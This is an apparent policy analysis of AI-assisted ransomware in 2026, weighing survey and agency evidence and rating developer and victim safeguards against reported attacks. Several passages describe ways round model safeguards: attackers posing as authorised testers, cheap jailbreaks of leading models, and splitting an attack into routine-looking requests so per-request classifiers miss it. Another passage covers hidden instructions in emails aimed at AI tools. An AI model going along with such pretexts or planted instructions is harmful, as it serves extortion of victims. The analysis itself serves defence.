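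Respondents may therefore have missed some uses of AI. They may also have assumed AI was used when it wasn't, because an email was well written or the attack moved quickly. AI attacks were often in the news in 2026, and respondents may have found it less embarrassing to blame a breach on AI than on an old password.

A bigger survey would not fix this. With 1,200 randomly chosen respondents, the margin of error on the 84% would be only about two percentage points. If the respondents were guessing, asking 12,000 would give a more precise average of their guesses.

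Semperis sells protection against such attacks and announced the results under a headline about "Increases in AI-Driven Attacks" (Semperis, 2026). One year's survey can't show an increase unless the company had asked similar people the same question before.

*Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness* (Palmer, 2026) reports on a survey by Proofpoint, which sells email security. Of the organisations hit by ransomware, 65% said AI had made the attack more effective. Proofpoint attributes this mainly to more convincing phishing emails, impersonation and password theft. When asked why the attack had got past their controls, 40% said the first message looked so legitimate that the employee suspected nothing.

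It's harder to judge whether AI made an attack more effective than whether the attacker used it, because the victim would have to know how the attack would have gone without AI. A fluent criminal, for example, can write a convincing email without AI. But Proofpoint's result suggests that many victims who report AI mean a better lure, not an AI agent inside the network. Ryan Kalember, Proofpoint's chief strategy officer, said that AI "hasn't fundamentally changed ransomware" but had improved the attacks that lead to it.

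The two surveys are good evidence that most ransomware victims now believe AI played a part, but weak evidence of how often it did. They also don't show how many criminals used an unrestricted model, since criminals can also use ordinary chatbots to write emails.

### The "marked rise" since September

Government agencies that handle incidents are better placed to notice a change. On November 24, 2026, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin reports that organisations in several sectors had described incidents involving agentic offensive frameworks, of which ARTEX was attracting the most attention. One such attack reportedly compromised the European Commission in October.

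The attackers exploited old weaknesses, and the NCSC judged that following established good practice would have prevented nearly all the cases it had seen. The agency said that cases had risen but not how many there were, so nobody outside it can tell how large the increase was.

Because these frameworks are noisy, investigators are less likely to have imagined the rise. But the NCSC also detects noisy attacks more readily than quiet ones. It warns that future frameworks may put more weight on stealth, in which case it could recognise fewer cases even as attacks increase.

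Three weeks earlier, officials were still talking mostly about future incidents. On November 3, Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials pointed to a surge in the number of flaws that software makers were finding and fixing, including more than a thousand in one month in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited such flaws.

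The two statements are compatible because AI was helping software makers find many new flaws, while the attackers the NCSC described three weeks later were mostly using it to search for old weaknesses.

That autumn, hackers turned up the temperature in supermarket fridges across Europe, spoiling food. Horne said this was not an AI attack, according to *UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, official says* (Burrows, 2026). The equipment was outdated, connected directly to the internet and protected by default passwords.

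### National incident counts

Britain's annual figures for serious attacks went down, though they might have been expected to rise if AI had greatly increased such attacks before September. POST, the British parliament's science and technology office, gives the figures from the NCSC's 2025 review, and The Next Web's *UK cyber agency warns of AI-powered ransomware on infrastructure by 2028* (2026) gives those from the 2026 review.

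| NCSC figure | 2025 review | 2026 review | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents the NCSC handled | 429 | 337 | Down 21% |
| Of these, "nationally significant" | 204 | 80 | Down 61% |

The second fall is so steep that it may reflect a change in how the NCSC rates incidents. Before the 2026 review came out, TechRound quoted Horne as saying that the number of nationally significant incidents had stayed "fairly steady", which is hard to reconcile with a drop from 204 to 80.

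The 2026 review covers the year to August 31, but the "marked rise" began in September, so the annual count is not evidence for or against it.

These counts are also a poor measure of ransomware or AI use, because they include spying and sabotage by governments and don't record whether the attacker used AI. The NCSC handled 200 incidents affecting Britain's critical infrastructure and its suppliers between January and May 2026. Horne said hostile states were behind three-quarters of attacks on that infrastructure over the past year, Computer Weekly reports.

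Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is roughly eight times the spring's daily rate. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI.

The timing is the main link to AI, since the increase came as ARTEX was spreading and at about the time the NCSC noticed its own rise. However, breach reports don't record which tools the intruders used. A single flaw in popular software, or a break-in at one supplier with hundreds of customers, could also cause a sudden jump in reports. Unauthorised access often comes before ransomware or extortion, but it is not the same thing. The figure is strong evidence that something changed in Japan in October, but only suggestive evidence that AI caused it.

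### The forecasts of 2024 and 2026

The NCSC has published forecasts about AI since January 2024. They use a scale shared by British intelligence analysts, on which each term stands for a range of probabilities. For example, "likely" means roughly 55% to 75%, and "highly likely" means roughly 80% to 90%.

The NCSC's first forecast, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, looked two years ahead. In its second, which ran to 2027, the NCSC said AI would "almost certainly" continue to make parts of an intrusion more effective and efficient, and so make attacks more frequent and intense. Its latest, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, runs to 2028 and draws on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and public sources.

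The NCSC's 2026 annual review and Horne's speeches also give judgements about the years up to 2028. The judgements in the table come from the review's chapter on AI, the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), from The Next Web, and from RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

| Year | Judgement | NCSC's term | Rough probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AI will increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks within two years | Almost certain | 95% or more |
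| 2024 | Criminals' use of AI to get into networks will add to the ransomware threat | Likely | 55–75% |
| 2024 | More advanced uses of AI in attacks will arrive before 2025 | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| 2026 | AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attackers | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| 2026 | Attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by 2028 | Highly likely | 80–90% |
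| 2026 | China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations by 2028 | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| 2026 | Attackers will use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028 | Likely | 55–75% |
| 2026 | AI will fundamentally change attackers' goals | Unlikely | 25–35% |

The forecast about critical infrastructure got the most attention, with headlines like Reuters' *Britain should expect AI cyberattack in next two years, NCSC says* (2026). The 80% to 90% is the probability that such an attack will happen, not the share of attacks that will involve AI, so one attack on one water company would fulfil the forecast. Whether an attack fits the forecast also depends on what counts as "AI-powered malware", since a program that queries a model during the attack, as the New York University prototype did, is much rarer than one that a criminal wrote with a model's help.

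The NCSC sells no security products, so it is a more disinterested source than Semperis or Proofpoint. But it has programmes to fund, and the same review described two AI defence projects with budgets totalling £130 million. Because it uses classified intelligence, it may know more than outsiders, but they cannot check its reasoning.

### How the 2024 forecast turned out

When the NCSC announced the first forecast, it said it expected AI to increase the global ransomware threat over the next two years. In the assessment itself, it expected AI to help criminals most with deceiving people, and also with finding targets and picking out valuable data.

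The assessment's judgement about data has held up well. It said that AI's ability to summarise quickly would help attackers identify valuable files, and by August 2025 the DragonForce group was selling an analysis service and GTG-2002 was using Claude to sort stolen records.

The NCSC underestimated how much AI would help criminals once they were inside a network. It rated AI's help with moving between machines as "minimal" for organised criminals and nonexistent for novices. It expected malware development, vulnerability research and movement through networks to keep depending on human expertise in the near term. Yet Claude helped GTG-2002 move between machines in the summer of 2025, well within the two-year forecast period. By spring 2026, just after that period ended, Aur0ra's agents were doing this with little direction. These are only a few cases, so the forecast could still have been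 right about the average criminal.

The 2024 assessment's main stated assumption was that there would be no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI", which it warned could have significant implications for malware and zero-days. Whether or not the models of 2026 meet that definition, they improved faster than the assessment forecast. Models could also improve faster than the forecasts for 2028 allow for.

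### Acceleration or transformation

In December 2025, SentinelLABS argued that language models were speeding up ransomware work but not fundamentally changing it. It saw measurable gains in speed, volume and the number of languages criminals could work in, but no entirely new kind of attack. It warned that with so little evidence available, people could easily mistake a few striking cases for a revolution. One exploit that caused alarm that month had been written by a language model and did not work.

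SentinelLABS expected "industrialized extortion", with better-chosen victims and demands tailored to each, and did not consider the risk small. It also thought AI was speeding up three existing trends: newcomers were finding it easier to start, small, short-lived crews were replacing large gangs, and the line between state hackers and criminals was blurring.

Other organisations think the change goes deeper. ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, argues that attackers are moving beyond using AI to be more productive and are starting to use AI-enabled malware in live operations. Its main example is a Chinese-backed group whose AI agents did 80% to 90% of the work in each operation, while people stepped in at four to six decision points. The group was not seeking ransoms, but the same division of labour would suit extortionists. In June 2026, the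 Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, said that AI would fundamentally transform both attack and defence, and warned: "The timeline is not years, it is months." After the Zero Energy result in December, the NCSC called the improvement in AI's offensive abilities a "major step change".

Much of this disagreement is only apparent. The officials agree with SentinelLABS about methods. Horne said the coming rise in incidents was "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us", and Burrows reports the NCSC's view that AI is more likely to scale up existing techniques than to find brand new vulnerabilities. "Step change" referred to what the best models could do in a test, while SentinelLABS was describing what ransomware criminals were doing a year earlier.

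The events of 2026 mostly support SentinelLABS's assessment of attackers' methods, since Aur0ra, JadePuffer and the ARTEX attackers all relied on familiar techniques. The most likely exception is the zero-day that Google attributed to AI, but it remains uncertain whether a model found the flaw.

SentinelLABS' view has held up less well on how many people an attack needs. It classed GTG-2002 as acceleration, although it noted that the campaign needed far fewer people than a typical well-resourced group would. If one person can do a team's work, AI could transform the ransomware business without any new techniques. The 2026 cases show that some criminals can work this way, but not yet that ransomware as a whole has changed. The NCSC's "marked rise" is too recent and too vague to establish such a change.

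### Victims and payments in 2026

If AI has transformed the ransomware business, criminals should be collecting more money or getting paid by more victims, but there is little evidence on payments for 2026. In the Semperis survey, 59% of respondents said their organisation had paid a ransom. Some paid to protect customers' information or limit disruption, and some because they could not get the attackers out of their systems.

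That figure can't be compared directly with estimates that most victims refuse to pay, because the survey included only successful attacks and an organisation hit three times had three chances to pay. The figure also doesn't show how much anyone paid, or whether attacks that victims linked to AI were more profitable than others.

Coveware, which helps companies respond to ransomware, argues in *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) that these campaigns have become much less effective since 2021. It reviewed five in which Cl0p used a zero-day in widely used business software to steal data from many organisations at once. In the first, in 2021, the exploit reportedly cost a few hundred thousand dollars and the campaign affected more than 100 organisations. Coveware estimates that close to a quarter of them paid, and Cl0p probably earned tens of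 millions of dollars. Victims at the time had little confidence that they could work out what had been stolen, and many saw paying as a practical way to make the problem go away.

A model that found zero-days cheaply would cut the largest known cost of a campaign like this. But the exploit cost a few hundred thousand dollars against tens of millions in income, so its price did not limit Cl0p's profit in 2021. If fewer victims now pay to keep stolen data private, criminals could use AI to break into many more organisations and still earn less from each. Attacks would then rise faster than criminal income, though the victims would still have had their data stolen.

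## Which safeguards would matter most

Nobody has run a controlled comparison of safeguards against AI-assisted ransomware, so the next best test is to judge whether each safeguard would have stopped the reported attacks, slowed them or had no effect.

On that test, victims' defences do best, because they work whichever model the criminal uses. Developers' safeguards would have slowed the criminals who used commercial models, but done little to slow those who used open ones. Developers' safeguards matter more for attacks that no criminal is publicly known to have carried out, such as taking over a hardened network with a model like GPT-6.2 Astra.

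### The reported cases

The table covers GTG-2002's data extortion, the Aur0ra ransomware attacks, the attacks that used ARTEX, the JadePuffer attack, and the planned zero-day attack that Google may have prevented. It leaves out the 3AM attack on British schools because Bitdefender could not establish that an AI agent was running the commands. "Stopped some" means the attack would probably have failed against some victims. "Slowed" means the criminals would have needed more time, skill or money.

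| Safeguard | GTG-2002 | Aur0ra | ARTEX attacks | JadePuffer | Planned zero-day attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter classifiers | Slowed | Slowed | Mostly untouched | Unknown | Unknown |
| Verified access | Slowed | Slowed | Mostly untouched | Unknown | Unknown |
| Monitoring of whole accounts | Slowed | Slowed | Mostly untouched | Unknown | Unknown |
| Protection of model weights | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Unknown | Unknown |
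| Holding back the most capable models | Unknown | Untouched | Untouched | Unknown | Unknown |
| Fast patching | Stopped some | Stopped some | Stopped some | Slowed | Untouched |
| Phishing-resistant login | Stopped some | Stopped some | Stopped some | Unknown | Mostly untouched |
| Less internet exposure | Stopped some | Slowed | Stopped some | Probably stopped | Stopped most |
| Endpoint detection with a quick response | Slowed | Stopped some | Stopped some | Slowed | Slowed |
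| Tested offline backups | Untouched | Less damage | Mostly untouched | Less damage | Unknown |

These entries are judgements based on the published accounts. The developers' rows have many unknowns because nobody has identified the model behind JadePuffer or the zero-day script, so nobody knows whose safeguards, if any, the criminals faced.

The developers' safeguards are rated "slowed" for GTG-2002 and Aur0ra because the people in both cases already knew how to break into networks and could have carried on by hand, against fewer victims. Aur0ra could also switch between several developers' models inside one coding assistant. The ARTEX attackers mostly used cheap Chinese models that rarely refused requests, so stricter classifiers at Anthropic or OpenAI would have affected few of them. The attacker in South Korea, who also used Claude, is an exception.

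### Classifiers and verified access

A classifier protects only the model it is applied to. When FAR.AI tested four leading models in 2026, it got past the safeguards on two of them for less than $300 each. A criminal needs only one model that will help, so better classifiers at the most careful developer mainly keep criminals from doing things that other models can't help with. The further ahead that developer's model is, the more this matters.

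Verified access makes strict classifiers more practical, because the developer can loosen the safeguards for customers whose identity it has checked and keep blocking risky security work for everyone else. GTG-2002 and Aur0ra both told the model that they were authorised testers. Under verified access, that claim would not loosen the safeguards, because the developer decides who qualifies before the conversation starts.

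Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic merged its two access programmes into three tiers in October 2026. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), the change gives vetted security teams access with reduced safeguards. OpenAI planned to extend Astra's advanced security abilities beyond its first testers through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

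A verified account is also more valuable to steal. Suspected ShinyHunters associates used an AI access key stolen from a victim to run attacks for about three weeks. If that key had belonged to a vetted security company, it could have come with fewer safeguards. Checking customers only when they apply is therefore not enough.

The scheme also leaves some defenders out. A volunteer who maintains a small open-source project may never apply, and a school probably has nobody who would know what to ask for. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic also turned away companies under Chinese control, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

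### Watching the whole account

A ransomware attack can consist of dozens of requests that each look like routine administration, much as the New York University prototype split its attack into separate tasks. A safeguard that judges each request separately can miss such an attack without making an obvious mistake.

Suppose one user in 1,000 is a criminal, and a certain kind of request is 1.3 times as likely to come from a criminal as from an honest user. After one such request, the user is still almost certainly honest, and blocking it would be unreasonable. After 30 requests, if each is independent evidence, the odds that the user is a criminal have risen by a factor of 1.3^30, or about 2,600, which makes the probability about 72%. Real requests are not fully independent, because one innocent job can explain many of them, so suspicion should grow more slowly. Even a 72% probability would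 justify having a person review the account, but not banning it automatically.

GTG-2002's account would have looked odd to such a person. Honest testers also break into networks, but they rarely test a hospital, a religious institution and a defence contractor in the same month, and they don't work out how much each could pay.

OpenAI says that its safeguards are now better at using context from several conversations, and that its monitoring of high-risk users takes more into account. The system card for GPT-6 Astra adds that OpenAI made the model harder to jailbreak over long sessions. Astra also refuses more requests from risky accounts, so suspicion that builds up in one conversation can make it more cautious in the next.

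Monitoring has to be fast to prevent harm. When an intrusion takes under three hours, a review the next morning comes too late for that victim, though it could still protect the next one. Criminals can also spread their work over several accounts, or over several developers' models so that no developer sees the whole pattern. Monitoring also requires the developer to keep and search the conversations of honest customers, some of whom will have good reasons to object.

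### Protecting the weights

No public report describes a criminal using weights stolen from a leading developer, so protecting weights would not have prevented the known cases in the table. This safeguard still should not rank last, because a theft would defeat classifiers, verified access and monitoring at once, and the developer could not undo it.

Some criminals are already trying to reach models they are not supposed to have. GTG-50020 attacked about thirty AI companies trying to get at an unreleased Claude model, and failed each time. Anthropic did not say whether the attacker wanted the model's weights or only to use it.

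Stolen weights would lose value as open-weight models caught up with the leading ones. If they trail by four to six months, as KBY Technologies summarises AISI's findings, a thief would have roughly that long before a comparable model was free to download. The thief would also need enough hardware to run the stolen model. Even so, a few months with a model like GPT-6.2 Astra could be enough for many attacks.

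### Holding a model back

A developer can also delay a model or restrict who gets it. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave to selected organisations in April 2026 through Project Glasswing. The programme began with about 50 partners, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations would join if they met the entry requirements. Constantin reports Amodei as saying that Anthropic held Mythos back for four months in all.

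In November, Anthropic went further. Amodei said the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause, which Amodei described in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), delayed some launches.

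Tying a release to the quality of the safeguards makes more sense than picking a date, because nobody knows how long the safeguards will take. But Anthropic sets the standard and decides when it has met it. It also continues to sell its existing public models during the pause. OpenAI took a similar but shorter pause before releasing Astra, delaying parts of its development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the protections.

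Neither delay would have affected Aur0ra or the ARTEX attackers, who used models much less capable than the best ones. The delays would have affected GTG-2002 only if a rule written in 2025 had covered ordinary coding agents, which it probably wouldn't have.

A delay by one company also helps only until a competitor releases something similar. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, finished AISI's cyber range The Last Ones about a month after Mythos Preview did. Amodei hopes restraint will spread because customers and job candidates reward it and other companies copy it. He is also proposing legislation, which suggests he doesn't expect setting an example to be enough.

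### What defenders did with the extra months

A delay is only useful if someone uses it. In Glasswing's first month or so, its partners and Anthropic found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). By October the programme had verified at least 129,000 flaws of all kinds, The Hacker News reports.

The best results came from organisations that control their own software. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. It could write the fixes itself and send them to users in the next update. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found about 2,000 bugs in its critical systems, 400 of them serious.

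Open-source projects depend on volunteers, and their results look much worse. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined Anthropic's public list of the flaws it had reported to such projects. The list marked 217 of its 37,966 findings as fixed, or about 0.6%. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings but recorded only 15 more fixes. VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, also noted that the maintainers of curl, a very widely used tool for transferring data, had judged that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. Curl is only one project, but every mistaken report takes up time that maintainers could have spent on a real one.

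*Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) accepts part of this criticism but points out that the list covers only open-source software, so it would omit a flaw that Microsoft or Cisco found in its own products and quietly fixed. The true share of fixed flaws is therefore probably higher than 0.6%, though outsiders can't tell by how much. The security writer Bruce Schneier complained about the same secrecy in June. His *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) says that almost none of the flaws had been patched and rejects the idea that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. If he is right about Mythos, restricting it delayed criminals less than Anthropic believed, since they could have found the same flaws with other models.

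Anthropic says progress is now limited by how quickly people can verify, disclose and patch the vulnerabilities AI finds. A longer delay would not remove that limit without funding for more maintainers.

Organisations then have to install the fixes. Ransomware criminals often attack through flaws that already have a fix, and a fix can show them where the flaw was. The Record reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI uncovers flaws that have gone unnoticed for years. Organisations that install updates within hours should end up safer than before, but those that take months could be less safe for a while because criminals will know about more of their flaws.

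Fixing many flaws may reduce break-ins by less than expected. If a network has ten flaws that would let an intruder in and its owner fixes nine, the intruder can still use the tenth. Fixes help most when they close nearly all the ways in, or when the remaining flaws are too hard for most criminals to find.

### Open weights

The case against releasing the weights of a very capable model is that nobody can undo the release. The developer loses all control over the released model, and anyone with some skill can remove its refusals, which matters more for more capable models.

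Defenders have good uses for such models too. A bank can run one on its own machines and check confidential code without sending it to an outside company. Researchers can study attacks without risking their accounts, as the New York University team did. A programmer in a country that Anthropic or OpenAI won't serve can use one to look for flaws.

Whether open releases do more good than harm depends partly on who has verified access to hosted models. A large security company that can already use a strong hosted model gains little from an open one, while a criminal who can't get past the hosted model's safeguards gains a lot. Defenders without verified access may have no other good model to use. A government restricting open releases would do less harm if it first made sure that schools, small companies and volunteers could get help some other way.

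National rules also don't bind foreign developers. The ARTEX attackers mostly used DeepSeek's models, and Aur0ra used one from Moonshot. Both companies are Chinese, so a British or American ban would not have applied to them. One country's restrictions keep a capability from criminals only while its developers are ahead of the best open model from anywhere else. That lead could still last several months, and a developer might use the time to let defenders work with the model before releasing the weights.

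An organisation deciding what to fix this winter should probably plan for open models to catch up with the Zero Energy results during 2027, as the NCSC forecasts.

### Closing the ways in

KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC's advice after the Zero Energy result begins with the systems an organisation has exposed to the internet. The organisation should disconnect any that don't need to be online. It should know which systems remain exposed, keep them updated, watch them for suspicious activity, and be able to isolate and restore them. The NCSC also suggests putting many of them behind a corporate login service or a VPN, a protected connection that only staff can use.

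Allowing only the company's own machines to connect to its database server would probably have prevented the damage in the JadePuffer case, because the agent seems to have reached that server across the internet using a working administrator login. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) similarly recommends restricting administration pages and backup systems to trusted networks, and listing all exposed systems, including forgotten ones such as supplier portals and the servers behind old mobile apps. An organisation that relies on a VPN also has to protect the VPN logins, because the VPN itself can be reached from the internet and Aur0ra gave its agents stolen VPN logins.

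The NCSC now asks organisations to install software makers' security fixes, or patches, "within hours (rather than days)" on systems that face the internet. This is because, in its forecast to 2027, the NCSC expected AI tools to increase attacks on unpatched systems. If an organisation can't scan, patch or monitor an old system, the NCSC advises taking it offline or replacing it, and assuming in the meantime that somebody may already have broken in.

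Few organisations can fix every flaw within hours. The FBI advises starting with flaws that lie on a path to critical systems or sensitive data, rather than the usual method of starting with those that have the highest severity scores. CircleID's *FBI Calls for Faster Cyber Defenses as AI Accelerates Attacks* describes this as judging a flaw by the access it would give an attacker. AI agents are good at combining several small mistakes, none of which would score highly, to take control of a whole network. The FBI also recommends that organisations run automated tests on their own networks to find such paths first. Honest organisations would want the same kind of model for this testing that criminals want.

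Phishing-resistant login protects against stolen passwords. With a passkey, the user's phone or computer holds a secret that it will use only with the genuine website, so an employee has no password or code to type into a fake one. The NCSC recommends passkeys wherever possible and a second proof of identity elsewhere. These measures would have stopped the Aur0ra attackers from using many of their stolen logins. They wouldn't have stopped the callers who posed as the IT help desk and persuaded employees to give them remote access, because those employees had already logged in.

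Software also logs in to other software, usually with a key or token that no person types. In one of the suspected ShinyHunters thefts, a single stolen token led to control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. The FBI advises replacing permanent keys with tokens that allow only one task and expire quickly, after which a thief can't use them.

### Limiting the damage

Endpoint detection gives victims a chance to notice intruders who get in despite other defenses. Many of today's AI agents are easy to notice because they try one thing after another, and in the Aur0ra logs most commands failed the first time. Markovic reports that Sophos, which sells endpoint detection software, concluded from that case that patching, phishing-resistant login and endpoint alerts still work, but that "successful defense relies on a quick response".

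A security team that checks its alerts in the morning will respond too late to an AI agent that attacks at night. The FBI therefore wants organisations to automate the first response, so that a computer immediately cuts off a suspicious machine or cancels a stolen login and people review the decision afterwards. But a false alarm could disconnect a machine that a hospital needs, so organisations will have to decide in advance which systems they can do without for an hour.

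Automatic containment does not require handing the defence over to AI agents, because a fixed rule can isolate a computer when it starts encrypting hundreds of files. Martin reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks autonomous AI defences are not yet mature enough to rely on and expects AI to help attackers more than defenders for now.

An organisation's own AI tools can add to the risk if they read emails or invoices from strangers, because an attacker can hide instructions in the text. The FBI says such tools should not be able to make payments, alter records or change settings unless a person approves. It is also cautious about blocking internet addresses that attackers have used, because the hosting company may have reassigned them to an innocent customer.

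Backups let a victim restore encrypted files without paying. At least one copy has to be offline, where an intruder who controls the network can't reach it. Some criminals look for backups, as an Aur0ra operator did by asking an agent to find a victim's backup servers. Somebody also has to test that the files can be restored. JadePuffer's victim could not have recovered its records by paying, so a backup was the only way to get them back.

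Backups do not protect victims from threats to publish stolen data. GTG-2002 made such threats without encrypting any files, so even perfect backups would not have made its victims safer. Of the technical measures here, only keeping the intruder out or interrupting the copying of data protects against this threat.

### Flaws that have no fix yet

Patching can't help against a zero-day until the software's maker releases a fix. Phishing-resistant login may not help either. The script Google found bypassed the second login check in an administration tool, so strengthening that check would not have helped if the attacker could skip it.

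Reducing software's exposure to the internet still works. The attackers were planning a mass attack on a web-based tool, and they could not have reached copies that accepted connections only from a company's own network. This measure helps even when an organisation doesn't know which of its programs has an undiscovered flaw, which is a good reason to rank it near the top of the safeguards.

Endpoint detection is also still somewhat useful, because an intruder who gets in through an unknown flaw usually then does familiar things, such as collecting passwords and moving between machines. Strong logins elsewhere in the network make those later steps harder. Offline backups work however the intruder got in. AISI's range had no defenders, so it is unclear how much a good security team would have changed the Zero Energy result.

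Zero-days are the strongest argument for developers to use classifiers and limit release. A victim has fewer defences against a flaw that nobody knows about, and the models that are best at finding such flaws are still hosted. Anthropic aims to block this ability, which it calls "high-uplift vulnerability finding".

### Two layers in numbers

The effects of developers' and targets' safeguards multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals attempt 1,000 AI-assisted attacks. Developers stop 90% of them, which leaves 100. Targets stop 95% of those, so 5 succeed.

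Without the developers' layer of safeguards, all 1,000 attempts reach the targets, which stop 95% of them, so 50 succeed. To get back to 5, the targets would have to stop 99.5%. That means failing only a tenth as often, and thousands of organisations would have to manage it at the same time.

Developers' safeguards only affect criminals who use a hosted model. If 400 of the 1,000 attempts use a privately run model instead, developers can stop only 90% of the other 600. That leaves 460 attempts, of which 23 succeed. As more criminals move to open models, the number of successful attempts gets closer to 50, even if the developers' classifiers work as well as before.

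The sums also assume independence, meaning that the targets are as likely to stop an attempt that got past the developers' safeguards as any other attempt. This is probably wrong, because criminals who can get past those safeguards are likely to be more skilled than those who can't, and so harder for the targets to stop. Suppose the targets would still stop 950 of all 1,000 attempts, but only 70 of the 100 that get past the developers. Then 30 attacks succeed with both layers in place, compared with 50 without the developers' safeguards. The safeguards therefore prevent 20 successful attacks, rather than the 45 given by the simple calculation.

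The error could also go the other way, because a criminal whom one developer turns away may continue with a weaker model that makes more mistakes and sets off more alarms, which would make the attacks easier to stop. Someone who fails against a well-defended company can try a worse-defended one the next day, so the organisations with the weakest defences will suffer most of the successful attacks. An average of 95% hides these large differences between targets.
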